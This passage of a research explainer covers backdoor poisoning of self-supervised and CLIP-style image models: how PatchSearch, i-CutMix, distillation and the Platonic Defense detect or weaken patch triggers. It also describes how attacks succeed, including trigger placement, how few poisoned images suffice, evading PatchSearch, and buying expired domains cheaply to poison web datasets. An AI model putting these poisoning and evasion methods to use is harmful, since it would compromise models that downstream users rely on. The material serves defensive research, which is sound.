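The conference slides by Tejankar and colleagues illustrate the score with a flip set of three images. Pasting the patch on them moves two to the patch's cluster, so the score is 2. The real flip set has 1,000 images. Suppose a patch comes from an image in cluster 7, which already contains one flip image. If cluster 7 contains 640 flip images after PatchSearch pastes the patch on all 1,000, the score is 639. A patch showing a dog's muzzle from a clean image might move only three or four flip images.

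The flip set consists of the images closest to their cluster centres. These are the hardest to move to another cluster, because their embeddings have to change a lot before another centre becomes the nearest. Using them keeps the scores of harmless patches low.

The flip set comes from the suspect data, and Tejankar and colleagues do not require all of it to be clean. A few poisoned images in the set should have little effect. Those already in the trigger's cluster cannot move there, so they slightly lower a real trigger's score, but the trigger can still move the other flip images.

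Unlike SentiNet, PatchSearch has no separate test with random noise. Such a test is less necessary because all candidate triggers are the same size and hide the same amount of each flip image, so differences in score mostly reflect what the patches contain. PatchSearch also ignores images that move to any cluster other than the patch's own, whereas PoisonCAM counts every change of cluster, including changes that occur only because the patch hides the object.

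A smaller flip set makes the scores less reliable. With a vision transformer and a poisoning rate of 0.5%, Tejankar and colleagues measured what share of the 20 highest-scoring images were poisoned. For the target class "ambulance", the share was 5% with 10 flip images, 60% with 100, and 80% with either 316 or 1,000. For Rottweilers, 32 flip images were enough to reach 100%. A flip set about a third of the default size may therefore work as well, although they tested only these two classes.

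### Searching for poisoned clusters

Scoring every image would be slow. With 127,000 images and a flip set of 1,000, the network would have to process 127 million patched images. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, nearly all of that work would go into testing clean images. PatchSearch therefore looks for suspicious clusters and scores mostly the images in them.

In each round, the program

1. picks two random images from every remaining cluster and computes their poison scores;
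2. gives each cluster the highest score found among its images;
3. drops the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores.

The search ends when no clusters are left. PatchSearch then ranks all the images it has scored.

With 1,000 clusters, the first round scores 2,000 images, the second 1,500 and the third 1,125. The total is

2,000 × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + …) = 2,000/0.25 = 8,000 images,

or about 6% of the training set. The search lasts about 24 rounds, so it can score nearly 50 images from the clusters that survive longest and only two from those it drops first.

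A poisoned cluster can stay in the search even if the first two images picked from it are clean. Suppose half of a cluster's images are poisoned and Grad-CAM always finds the trigger. The chance of picking two clean images is 25%, but the search drops the cluster only if its score is also among the lowest quarter. If the cluster stays, the next round picks two more images from it. A cluster's score is the highest score among its picked images, so one clearly poisoned image is enough to keep it in the search.

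Tejankar and colleagues varied how quickly the search drops clusters, again with "ambulance" as the target class. The table shows the results with 1,000 clusters and two images per cluster in each round.

| Clusters dropped per round | Share of training set scored | Poisoned images in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8% | 4 |
| 52% | 3.0% | 9 |
| 30% | 5.3% | 15 |
| 25% (default) | 6.4% | 16 |
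| 17% | 9.4% | 20 |
| 10% | 16.0% | 20 |

The default search is a compromise between speed and the number of poisoned images found. For this class, scoring four images per cluster in each round, while still dropping a quarter of the clusters, raised the number of poisoned images among the top 20 results to 19 but doubled the number of images scored.

The number of clusters also matters. With only 100 clusters, the results were erratic. When the search dropped 17% of the clusters per round, 16 of the 20 top-scoring images were poisoned if it scored four images per cluster, none if it scored eight, and all 20 if it scored ten. These clusters contain about 1,270 images on average, so a group of 650 poisoned images may share a cluster with many clean ones, and the search can drop that cluster before picking a poisoned image. Tejankar and colleagues conclude that scoring more than 6% of the images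 generally works well.

### From 20 patches to all the poisoned images

The search finds a few strongly suspicious images, but the defender needs to remove nearly all the poisoned ones. Removing the images with the highest poison scores is not reliable enough. When Tejankar and colleagues scored the whole training set, they would in some cases have had to remove many clean images to catch most of the poisoned ones. A poisoned image can score low if, for example, the candidate trigger includes only part of the patch.

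PatchSearch trains a separate network, the poison classifier, to recognise the patches. To make the training data, PatchSearch resizes the candidate triggers from the 20 highest-scoring images to between 20 and 80 pixels and pastes them at random positions on training images. Images with a pasted patch get the label 1, for "poisoned", and the original training images get the label 0. The defender creates these labels automatically, so nobody has to look at the images. The classifier is a small version of ResNet-18 with half the usual number of blocks.

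Some of the labels are wrong, because the original training set contains the 650 poisoned images that the defender is trying to find, and these are also labelled 0. If the classifier memorised those labels, it would fail to detect the poisoned images. To reduce this risk, PatchSearch leaves the 10% of images with the highest poison scores out of the training data. It also applies strong random crops and colour changes to the remaining images, which makes individual images harder to memorise.

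PatchSearch also stops training the classifier early. This normally requires a validation set with reliable labels, which the defender does not have, so PatchSearch treats the 20 highest-scoring images as poisoned and the 20 lowest-scoring ones as clean, and keeps all 40 out of the training data. Every 20 training steps, it measures the classifier's F1 score on these images, which is high only when both precision and recall are high. Training stops when F1 has not changed for ten measurements in a row, or after 2,000 steps. Each step uses 32 images, so the classifier trains on at most 64,000 images, about half the size of the training set, and has little opportunity to memorise wrong labels.

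The 40 validation labels are also guesses. If the top 20 includes clean images, the classifier learns to recognise harmless patches, and doing so raises its validation score. This is a reason to use only a few top-ranked images. Tejankar and colleagues found that with BYOL and ResNet-18, 99.5% of the top 20 were poisoned, compared with 84.0% of the top 100. They recommend using no more than 20.

PatchSearch trains five classifiers and averages their predictions to make the results more stable. It then applies them to the whole training set and removes every image they label as poisoned. In the main tests, this removed about 98% of the poisoned images. It also removed some clean images, but losing them did little harm to the final model.

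PatchSearch does not check whether a data set is poisoned. If the set is clean, the classifier will still learn to recognise patches from the highest-scoring images, and the filter will remove clean images that contain something similar. A defender who wants to know whether an attack took place can look at the 20 top-ranked images. If they show the same coloured square on many different backgrounds, the data set is almost certainly poisoned.

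### Choosing the patch size

A defender does not know the trigger's size, so they have to choose w without it. If w is much too small, the candidate triggers contain only fragments of the real one, and nearly all score low. If w is much too large, each patch hides most of the image, so even a harmless patch moves many images to the patch's own cluster. In both cases, poisoned and clean images have similar scores. When w is close to the trigger's size, a few patches score far higher than the rest.

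Tejankar and colleagues therefore suggest trying several values of w and choosing the one with the highest relative standard deviation, which is the standard deviation of the poison scores divided by their mean. Dividing by the mean matters because larger patches tend to have higher scores.

Suppose 95 of 100 patches score 10 and the other five score 600 when w = 50. The mean is 39.5 and the standard deviation is about 129, so the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 3.3. When w = 150, half of the patches score 500 and half score 900. The standard deviation rises to 200, but the mean rises to 700, so the ratio is 0.29. The ratio correctly favours the smaller patch, even though the larger one has the higher standard deviation.

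Tejankar and colleagues tried values of w between 10 and 200 pixels against a trigger 50 pixels wide. The top 20 contained the most poisoned images when w was near 50, and in every case the w with the highest ratio was also the most accurate. They also used this procedure against triggers 75 and 100 pixels wide, and the filter still stopped the attack.

However, the main experiments used a fixed w of 60, which is close to the true size. They show how well PatchSearch works with a good value of w, while the evidence that a defender can find one comes from these smaller tests. Trying several values also takes more computation, because the defender can reuse the network and clusters but has to repeat the scoring for each value.

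### What the defence costs

On ImageNet-100 with ViT-B, a large vision transformer, PatchSearch took 1.5 hours on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, while training the network without labels took about 16 hours. Tejankar and colleagues report separately that they trained such models on eight A100 cards, which are more powerful. If the 16 hours refer to those cards, PatchSearch accounts for an even smaller share of the total computation than of the total time.

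Most of the extra time goes to training a second model. If both networks are the same size, the search and the two training runs take about 33.5 hours in total, compared with 16 for a single run. The search itself adds less than a tenth to the time of a single run. A developer who has already trained a model on the suspect data only needs to run the search and the second training run.

The first model may not need full training, because it only has to learn the backdoor. Tejankar and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with BYOL for 200 passes through the data and tested it at regular intervals. With Rottweiler as the target class, the trigger caused 3,145 target errors after 60 passes and 1,927 after 200. With ambulance as the target class, it caused 285 after 60 passes, 1,042 after 100 and 896 after 200. For both classes, the backdoor was at least as strong halfway through training as at the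 end.

If the same were true of the vision transformer, stopping the first run halfway would save about eight hours and bring the total to 25.5 hours. But Tejankar and colleagues measured only the strength of the attack in these partly trained networks, and did not test whether PatchSearch could find the poisoned images with them. Choosing when to stop would also involve some guesswork, because the backdoor developed at different speeds in the two classes and a defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure the backdoor's strength.

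## How well does retraining on data cleaned by PatchSearch work?

In tests published in 2023, Tejankar and colleagues found that PatchSearch removed nearly all the poisoned images, and that networks retrained on the remaining data were almost free of the backdoor. They used Saha and colleagues' attack, mostly on ImageNet-100. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are averages over ten pairs of target class and trigger, measured with a frozen network and a linear classifier fitted on 1% of the labelled images.

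### What the filter removed

The table shows how well the filter found the poisoned images. MoCo v3 is a version of MoCo adapted to vision transformers.

| Network used for the search | Poisoning rate | Poisoned share of the top 20 | Recall | Precision | Images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, BYOL | 0.5% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 58.8% | 1,115 |
| ViT-B, MoCo v3 | 0.5% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 48.3% | 1,567 |
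| ViT-B, MoCo v3 | 1.0% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 59.5% | 2,368 |

A recall of 98% to 99% means that the filter missed about 8 to 13 poisoned images. Saha and colleagues' attack on MoCo v2 had almost no effect with 65 poisoned images, so the missed images should be too few to plant the backdoor again.

About half of the removed images were clean, but these clean images were a small part of the data set. In the ViT-B test at 0.5%, the filter removed about 925 clean images, a false removal rate of 0.7%. The rates in the other two tests were about 0.4% and 0.9%.

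In the same ViT-B test, about 642 of the 1,567 removed images were poisoned, or 41%, but the average precision over the ten target classes was 48.3%. The filter therefore seems to remove far more clean images for some target classes than for others.

At a poisoning rate of 1%, every training image of the target class contains the patch. A filter with 99% recall therefore removes almost the entire class, leaving only about 13 of its images to train the final network.

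### Accuracy and attack success after retraining

Tejankar and colleagues trained each type of network on clean, poisoned and filtered data. The table compares the results on test images with the trigger.

| Final network and poisoning rate | Patched accuracy: clean data | Patched accuracy: poisoned data | Patched accuracy: filtered data | ASR: poisoned data | ASR: filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
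| ViT-B, MoCo v3, 1.0% | 64.7% | 37.7% | 63.7% | 51.2% | 1.5% |
| ViT-B, MoCo v3, 0.5% | 64.6% | 46.9% | 64.5% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-18, BYOL, 0.5% | 60.6% | 35.3% | 61.5% | 42.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-18, MoCo v2, 0.5% | 46.5% | 40.9% | 46.3% | 14.2% | 0.8% |

For the first row, the paper's abstract gives 38.2% as the patched accuracy before filtering, but the results for the individual classes average 37.7%.

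The networks trained on clean data had an ASR of 0.5% to 0.7%, so filtering brought the ASR close to that baseline in all four settings. Clean accuracy was at most 0.6 points lower than without the filter. The BYOL network trained on filtered data was slightly more accurate than the one trained on clean data, on both patched and ordinary images. Differences this small probably reflect chance variation between training runs.

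The largest remaining effect was in the 1% test, where the filtered networks made 76 target errors on patched images, compared with 27 for a clean network. The trigger explains only part of this difference, because the filtered networks also made more target errors on ordinary images (43, compared with 19 for the clean network). The trigger added about 33 errors in the filtered networks and 9 in the clean one. The other extra errors may come from removing nearly all images of the target class, since a network trained on hardly any images of a class is likely to confuse it with others.

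Such damage would barely show in overall accuracy, because even a network that misclassified the whole target class would lose at most one percentage point. An attacker who can poison every image of a class might use the filter to delete that class from the training data, and a defender would have to check each class separately to notice.

Results for individual classes were also good. Across the four settings and ten target classes, Tejankar and colleagues found at most 183 target errors after filtering, an ASR of 3.7%. This maximum occurred for vacuum cleaners at a poisoning rate of 1%, where even the clean network made 114 target errors. For tabby cats at the same rate, filtering reduced target errors from 3,670 to 87, while the clean network made 4.

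### An unexplained result for laptops

One BYOL result before filtering is hard to interpret. With "laptop" as the target class, patched accuracy was 16.1%, the lowest of the ten classes, but the network made only 356 target errors. A clean network had a patched accuracy of 60.4%, so the poisoned network misclassified about 2,200 more images. If both of the poisoned network's figures are correct, it assigned most of those extra images to classes other than laptop.

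No other class shows this pattern. In the same test, the four other classes with a patched accuracy below 35% all had more than 2,300 target errors. A misplaced decimal point in the published figure of 355.8 would explain the difference, because 3,558 would fit the other results. However, the published average over the ten classes is correct only with 355.8, so the mistake would have to have been made before the averaging. With 3,558, the average ASR before filtering would be about 48% instead of 42%.

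If the published figure is correct, the patch caused many errors, most of which ASR didn't count because the model assigned the images to classes other than the attacker's. Those errors would still lower patched accuracy. Either way, the filter worked, since patched accuracy rose to 60.9% and target errors fell to 38 after retraining.

### When the first network is a poor detector

PatchSearch can only find a trigger that the first network reacts to. When Tejankar and colleagues used a ResNet-18 trained with MoCo v2 for the search, only 52.5% of the 20 highest-scoring images were poisoned. Taking only the top five did not help, since 52.0% of those were poisoned. A poison classifier trained on such a mixture would be unreliable.

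They therefore filtered the data with a ViT-B network and retrained the ResNet-18 on the filtered data. The MoCo v2 row in the retraining table shows that this data was good enough for the ResNet-18, but they could not have used the ResNet-18 to filter it. Training a ViT-B for the search also takes more compute.

The MoCo v2 backdoor was weak on average, with an ASR of 14.2%, but its strength varied widely. The trigger caused 1,902 target errors for tabby cats, or 38%, and 103 for ambulances, or 2%. The search may have worked well for the strong backdoors and failed for the weak ones, but the published average for the top 20 does not show whether it did. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot tell in advance whether a network is suitable for the search. If the top 20 images show no repeated patch, the defender could try another type of network.

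PatchSearch can also miss poisoned images if its search settings are poor, even with a suitable network. One set of searches used a ViT-B network, with "ambulance" as the target class, and scored two images from each of 100 clusters per round. The top 20 images included no poisoned ones at any of the six pruning speeds tested. These searches scored at most 1.6% of the training set. With 1,000 clusters and ten images per cluster, all of the top 20 were poisoned at every speed, but the searches scored between 8.8% and 59.3% of the training set.

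### Filtering a clean data set

Tejankar and colleagues also ran PatchSearch on the clean version of ImageNet-100. It removed about 6,000 images, or 5% of the set. After retraining, accuracy on images with a trigger pasted on fell from 64.6% to 63.2%, and the number of target errors rose from 27 to 33. They call the loss of accuracy small.

The filter removed more than six times as many clean images from this unpoisoned set as from the poisoned set in the ViT-B test at a 0.5% poison rate. This is probably because the poison classifier had no trigger to find and instead learned patterns common in ordinary images.

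SCR, a filter for labelled data, removed nothing from clean data sets, but it also requires trusted images. A class in ImageNet-100 has about 1,270 training images, so losing 6,000 would be minor if the loss were spread evenly across classes but severe if it fell on a few.

### Larger patches and other data sets

Tejankar and colleagues also varied the patch and the data. Each cell in the table lists the results for clean, poisoned and filtered training data, in that order.

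| Test | Patched accuracy | Target errors |
|---|---|---|
| Patch 75 pixels wide | 55.0%, 36.4%, 55.8% | 19, 1,588, 25 |
| Patch 100 pixels wide | 45.6%, 20.4%, 46.7% | 15, 2,482, 35 |
| Five patches on each poisoned image | 64.6%, 42.0%, 64.7% | 27, 1,997, 42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 54.3%, 26.5%, 57.0% | 741, 6,187, 816 |
| Food101 | 39.4%, 12.4%, 40.7% | 28, 3,127, 32 |

The first two tests used a ResNet-18 trained with BYOL, with Rottweiler as the only target class. The 100-pixel patch covers 20% of the image, enough to hide much of the object, so even the clean network was only 45.6% accurate on patched images. Filtering removed nearly all the additional damage from the backdoor.

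In the third test, the attacker pasted the trigger five times on each poisoned training image, covering about a quarter of it. With a ViT-B network and a poisoning rate of 0.5%, this raised the number of target errors from 1,709 to 1,997. Filtering the training data reduced it to 42, about the same as after filtering against the ordinary attack.

The CIFAR-10 test used 8×8-pixel triggers on 32×32-pixel images, with "airplane" as the target class. The published attack success rates (ASR), 61.9% before filtering and 8.2% after, are the number of images misclassified as airplanes divided by all 10,000 test images. Excluding the 1,000 actual airplanes from the total raises the rates to 68.7% and 9.1%. The clean network's rate is 8.2% on the same basis, so most of the misclassifications that remain after filtering are ordinary mistakes.

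On CIFAR-10, removing the 10% of clusters with the highest scores eliminated every poisoned image, so the poison classifier was unnecessary. This method is less precise than the classifier, because it removes about 5,000 images to eliminate 250 poisoned ones if those clusters are of average size. Clean accuracy after retraining was 78.7%, compared with 79.0% for the poisoned network.

The Food101 test is closer to how people use self-supervised networks, since they often train a network on one collection of images and apply it to another. Food101 contains photographs of 101 kinds of food. Tejankar and colleagues chose one kind, pasted the trigger on all 700 of its training images and added them to ImageNet-100. They trained a ResNet-18 on this mixture with BYOL, then trained a linear classifier on clean Food101 images to recognise food.

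The trigger caused an average of 3,127 target errors out of a possible 5,000, an ASR of 63%. Errors ranged from 2,158 for panna cotta to 4,317 for deviled eggs across the four dishes tested. An attacker can therefore target a class that is missing from the rest of the training collection. PatchSearch had a recall of 99.7% and a precision of 54.8% in this test, and the network trained on the filtered data made about as many target errors as the clean network.

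### i-CutMix: weakening the backdoor during training

Another way to defend a network is to change its training so that it relies less on small patches. CutMix, an augmentation method for labelled data, cuts a random rectangle from one training image, pastes it on another and trains the network to predict both labels in proportion to the area each image occupies. i-CutMix adapts this to unlabelled data by treating each training image as its own class. If a share λ of the mixed picture still shows image a and the rest shows image b, the loss is

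λ · L(a) + (1 − λ) · L(b),

where L(a) is the loss when another view of image a counts as the correct match. If a crop of a bus covers 30% of a picture of a dog, for example, the dog counts for 0.7 of the loss and the bus for 0.3.

i-CutMix does not look for poisoned images, so it needs no first network and no search. Tejankar and colleagues tested it on the poisoned data and on the data filtered by PatchSearch.

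| Final network and poisoning rate | ASR: i-CutMix alone | ASR: i-CutMix and PatchSearch | Clean accuracy: no defence | Clean accuracy: both defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, MoCo v3, 1.0% | 8.8% | 0.8% | 70.7% | 75.0% |
| ViT-B, MoCo v3, 0.5% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 70.6% | 75.2% |
| ResNet-18, BYOL, 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.5% | 66.5% | 66.8% |
| ResNet-18, MoCo v2, 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 50.0% | 55.3% |

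The 4.7% in the second row comes from the results for individual classes. The paper's summary table gives 4.9%, apparently because of a wrong digit in the number of target errors.

In the first setting, i-CutMix alone reduced the ASR from 51.2% to 8.8% and also made the network more accurate on ordinary images. But it left a usable backdoor in some classes. For vacuum cleaners at a poisoning rate of 1%, the trigger still caused 903 target errors, an ASR of 18%. Adding PatchSearch reduced these errors to 63.

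The two defences work well together because the filter removes most of the poisoned images and i-CutMix weakens the effect of those the filter misses. However, a defender should not use i-CutMix when training the first network, because weakening the backdoor makes the trigger harder to find. Unlike i-CutMix, the filter also provides evidence of an attack, and the defender can try to trace the source of the removed images.

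### Why i-CutMix works

Tejankar and colleagues changed parts of i-CutMix to see which ones mattered. They used a ViT-B network with Rottweiler as the target class and a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

| Change to training | Clean accuracy | Patched accuracy | Target errors with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 42.9% | 1,412 |
| i-CutMix | 75.6% | 70.5% | 268 |
| Pasted crops, without the weighted loss | 71.4% | 68.7% | 104 |
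| Black boxes instead of crops | 71.5% | 42.3% | 1,333 |
| Random noise instead of crops | 70.5% | 46.7% | 1,480 |

The pasted crops provide the protection, while most of the gain in clean accuracy comes from the weighted loss. The network made fewer target errors without the weighted loss, but the test covered only one class, so this result may not hold generally.

Covering part of the image with black boxes or noise instead of crops gave almost no protection, so the defence does not work simply by hiding the trigger in some of the training images. Tejankar and colleagues believe that the crops force the network to base its decisions on the whole image. This is plausible, because a network can easily learn to ignore a black box, but a crop of a bus contains real features that could mislead a network that relies on one small region.

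They tested this idea on clean networks using PatchSearch's poison score. They scored every clean training image and summed the highest score from each class. With i-CutMix, the total was 71.3% lower for a ResNet-18 trained with BYOL and 45.4% lower for a ViT-B trained with MoCo v3. Small patches therefore influenced the network less, even without a trigger. This supports the explanation but does not rule out others.

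### Distillation on trusted images

A defender who already has a backdoored network can use it to train a new one by distillation, in which the new network, the student, learns to imitate the existing one, the teacher. If the defender uses only clean images, the student learns how the teacher represents ordinary objects but is never trained on the teacher's response to the trigger. Saha and colleagues proposed this defence in their 2021 paper on the attack. It requires no labels, but the defender needs a large set of images known to be free of poison.

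Tejankar and colleagues compared PatchSearch's results with those of the earlier paper for a ResNet-18 trained with MoCo v2 at a poisoning rate of 1%. The number of trusted images is given as a share of the training set.

| Network | Trusted images | Clean accuracy | Patched accuracy | Target errors with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 49.9% | 47.0% | 23 |
| Backdoored | 0% | 50.1% | 31.8% | 1,683 |
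| Distilled | 25% | 44.6% | 42.0% | 38 |
| Distilled | 10% | 38.3% | 35.7% | 45 |
| Distilled | 5% | 32.1% | 29.4% | 54 |
| PatchSearch | 0% | 49.4% | 45.9% | 50 |

Distillation removes the backdoor even with few trusted images, but they are too few for the student network to learn the teacher's other abilities. With 25% of the data, or about 32,000 trusted images, the student misclassified slightly fewer images as the target class than the PatchSearch network did, but it was 4.8 points less accurate on ordinary images. With 5%, it was less accurate on patched images than the backdoored network, so this defence would harm most users more than the attack would.

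PatchSearch has the better balance of ASR and clean accuracy here, provided that it finds the poison, which distillation does not need to do. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested distillation against their newer attack, Noisy Alignment, using 5%, 10% and 25% of the data as trusted images. Distillation reduced the ASR to below 1%, again with a large loss of clean accuracy.

### Fine-tuning and masked autoencoders

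The developer can fine-tune the network, which means continuing to adjust all its weights on the clean labelled images, instead of fitting only a linear classifier on them. This might overwrite the backdoor.

Tejankar and colleagues found that fine-tuning only partly removed the backdoor. In the ViT-B network with a poisoning rate of 0.5%, it reduced target errors from 1,709 to 686, an ASR of 14%, and raised patched accuracy from 46.9% to 63.3%. A network protected by both PatchSearch and i-CutMix made only 19 target errors without fine-tuning and 17 with it, and fine-tuning raised its clean accuracy from 75.2% to 78.1%. Fine-tuning is therefore useful when added to these defences, although it is weak by itself.

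Larger changes to the weights could erase more of the backdoor, but Tejankar and colleagues warn that the network would lose what it had learned from the unlabelled images and overfit the small labelled set. Fine-tuning also produces a separate network for every task, while a frozen network can serve many tasks with a small classifier for each.

Another option is to choose a training method that resists the attack. Masked autoencoders seemed to do so in Saha and colleagues' tests, but they need more labelled data than MoCo v3 to perform well. Tejankar and colleagues compared undefended masked autoencoders with MoCo v3 networks protected by PatchSearch and i-CutMix, using fine-tuned ViT-B networks for both. With 1% of the labels, the autoencoders averaged 65.7% accuracy on ordinary images and 98 target errors on images with the trigger, across four target classes. The protected MoCo v3 networks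 averaged 78.2% accuracy and 17 target errors.

With 10% of the labels, the gap in clean accuracy nearly disappeared (84.0% against 84.9%), but the autoencoder's patched accuracy was still lower (75.6% against 83.0%). The pattern was similar for clean networks that their developers had trained on the full ImageNet. MoCo v3 led by 13 points with 1% of the labels and by 1.2 points with 10%. The choice of method depends partly on how many labelled images are available.

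### Later tests by other groups

The group that designed PatchSearch reported the recall of 98% to 99%, for an attack published in 2021. At least two other groups have tested the filter and got much worse results. Qian and colleagues found few triggers among the highest-ranked patches in a 2023 test, and Chen and colleagues' Noisy Alignment attack evaded PatchSearch in tests with MoCo and SimSiam. All three groups stood to gain from the results they reported, since the first had designed PatchSearch, Qian and colleagues were proposing a rival filter, and Chen and colleagues were proposing a stronger attack.

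The network may have contributed to the 2025 result, because Chen and colleagues used a ResNet-18 trained with MoCo v2 by default, the same combination that had made a poor detector in 2023. However, the 2023 detector probably did poorly because the backdoor was weak, whereas Noisy Alignment's backdoor was strong on this combination.

The way Noisy Alignment builds its poisoned images may be a better explanation. Each one places a clean picture of the target class beside a picture of something else with the trigger in the middle. If the target object determines the whole image's cluster, PatchSearch's heatmap may highlight that object instead of the trigger, and the filter would then cut out and test the wrong region. An unfamiliar type of trigger cannot be the reason, because Chen and colleagues used the same kind of coloured square as Saha and colleagues.

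Other detection methods have also struggled with patches on larger images. Chen and colleagues tested DECREE and DeDe against Saha and colleagues' original attack on ImageNet-100. Both scored 0.52, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation of poisoned and clean images. On CIFAR-10, DeDe scored 0.82 against the same attack. PatchSearch's 2023 results on ImageNet-100 are much better, but the two groups tested under different conditions.

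### The Platonic Defense: protection without the training data

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method for users who download a finished network and cannot filter its training data. The method compares the suspect network with trusted ones. Large networks trained separately tend to represent the same image in compatible ways, but if a picture of a dog contains a trigger, the suspect network may represent it like images of the target class while the trusted networks still represent it like other pictures of dogs.

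The defender computes embeddings of many clean images with the suspect network and, by default, two trusted public networks, DINOv2 and the image encoder of SigLIP 2. Another network learns to tell whether a set of embeddings comes from a single image or from different images. A poor match between the suspect network's embedding of a new image and the trusted ones suggests that the image contains a trigger. A second version of the defence corrects the suspect embedding. It learns to remove random noise added to clean embeddings, using the trusted embeddings as a guide, and at test time it moves a suspicious embedding towards one that matches them.

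Chen and colleagues tested this defence on a ViT-B network against seven attacks, some of which used patches. The average ASR fell from 99.18% to 3.43%, and average patched accuracy rose from 0.60% to 66.49%. Clean accuracy did not fall. These figures aren't comparable with those for PatchSearch, because the attacks were much stronger and the attacker controlled the training. They compared the defence with five other test-time defences, but not with PatchSearch, which requires the training images.

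The defence depends on the trusted networks being clean. In a test with four of them, the ASR was 0% when all were clean. When one had a backdoor, the ASR rose to 25.7% if that network was SigLIP 2, but stayed at 0% if it was any of the other three. With backdoors in all four, it was 100%. The defence also has to run the trusted networks on every incoming image. A user who trusts DINOv2 or SigLIP 2 could often use one of those networks instead of the suspect one.

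## Can image-text collections from the web be poisoned, and can they be cleaned?

The main PatchSearch tests used a data set of about 127,000 images. Developers train much larger models on images and captions scraped from the web. Captions give an attacker a more direct way to link a patch to a class than unlabelled images do. A filter then has to find poisoned images at much lower poisoning rates.

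### How CLIP learns from captions

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes its two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which place images and texts in the same embedding space. Each training step uses a batch of N pairs and adjusts both networks to raise the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N mismatched ones. With CLIP's batch size of 32,768, each step compares about a billion mismatched pairs.

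The loss resembles the one for training on two views of an image, with the caption in place of the second view. It averages two terms, one comparing each image with all the captions in the batch and the other comparing each caption with all the images.

CLIP can classify images without any further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and the text encoder computes its embedding. CLIP then predicts the class whose text embedding is most similar to the image's embedding. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

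### The attack of 2021: a patch on 300 images

To plant a backdoor in a model trained on image-text pairs, an attacker pastes a patch on a variety of images and gives them captions about the target class. Training then moves the embeddings of images with the patch towards those of the captions. If the target is "basketball", the embedding of any test image with the patch should end up near that of the text "A photo of a basketball".

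In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) tested this on Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a set of three million captioned web images. Their 16-pixel-wide patch covered about 0.5% of each 224×224-pixel image. They took the captions from the training set by searching for texts that contained the name of the target class. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the set, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images did not fall significantly.

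The variety of captions matters because training can match a poisoned image to its caption in two ways. It can change the image encoder, which is what the attacker wants, or it can change the text encoder so that the caption's embedding moves towards the image's. If there are many different captions, moving the embeddings of images with the patch is simpler than moving the embedding of every caption.

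The poisoning rate is 50 times lower than in Saha and colleagues' main attack on unlabelled images, but the attack still uses about half as many poisoned images (300 compared with 650). The number may matter more than the rate. Carlini and Terzis found that 300 poisoned images had about the same effect in a set of 50,000 pairs as in one of three million. With 75 poisoned images, the effect weakened once the set grew beyond a million pairs. They measured the effect by how similar the embeddings of different images became when all carried the patch, because measuring the ASR reliably would have required training many more models.

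By the same measure, larger models were easier to attack. A model with one million adjustable weights never acquired the backdoor, one with five million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did. With fewer than 300 poisoned images, pasting the patch in the same corner every time worked better than placing it randomly. With more, random positions made the attack much stronger, and the patch then worked anywhere in a test image.

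Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) later reran this attack in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* and got an ASR of 100% at the same poisoning rate. Their captions followed the templates that CLIP users write for classification, such as "a photo of a banana", whereas Carlini and Terzis chose not to assume that the attacker knew those templates. This may explain the higher ASR, although the two groups' training settings also differed.

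### Buying the images behind the links

Both experiments assume that the attacker can get poisoned pairs into the training set. Many large collections make this possible because their maintainers publish only links and captions, due to storage costs, privacy and copyright. Users then download the images from the original websites. If a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images at the same links.

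In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues measured this risk for ten collections, seven of images with captions and three of faces with names. They looked up every domain name in the lists and checked which expired ones were for sale. The table shows six of the collections.

| Collection | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 |
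|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| CC12M | 12 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| CC3M | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| PubFig (faces) | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

Controlling 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M would have cost $60 in 2023. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. Later papers quote other prices. Huang and colleagues cite the study that made this estimate for a cost of $10 for 0.01% and $10,000 for 0.1%, but the study gives $60 for 0.01% and, for COYO-700M, at most $1,000 for 0.1%.

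New collections are vulnerable too. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains, which anyone could buy for less than $1,000 in total. The collection's makers had spent nearly a year gathering the links, and some domains had expired in that time.

The attack affects only people who download the collection after the attacker buys the domains. To estimate the number of downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each collection and logged the requests for images. Their server returned a "not found" error to each request. They counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled for a collection and at least half of that address's requests were for that collection. By this strict count, people downloaded CC3M at least 29 times a month.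 Over six months, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads of the ten collections.

An attacker who buys a domain controls the pictures but not the captions, which are fixed in the published list. The attacker can still target a class by putting patched pictures of any subject behind links whose captions mention that class. This would probably cost more per useful image than the $60 estimate implies, because that estimate assumes the attacker buys the cheapest images regardless of their captions.

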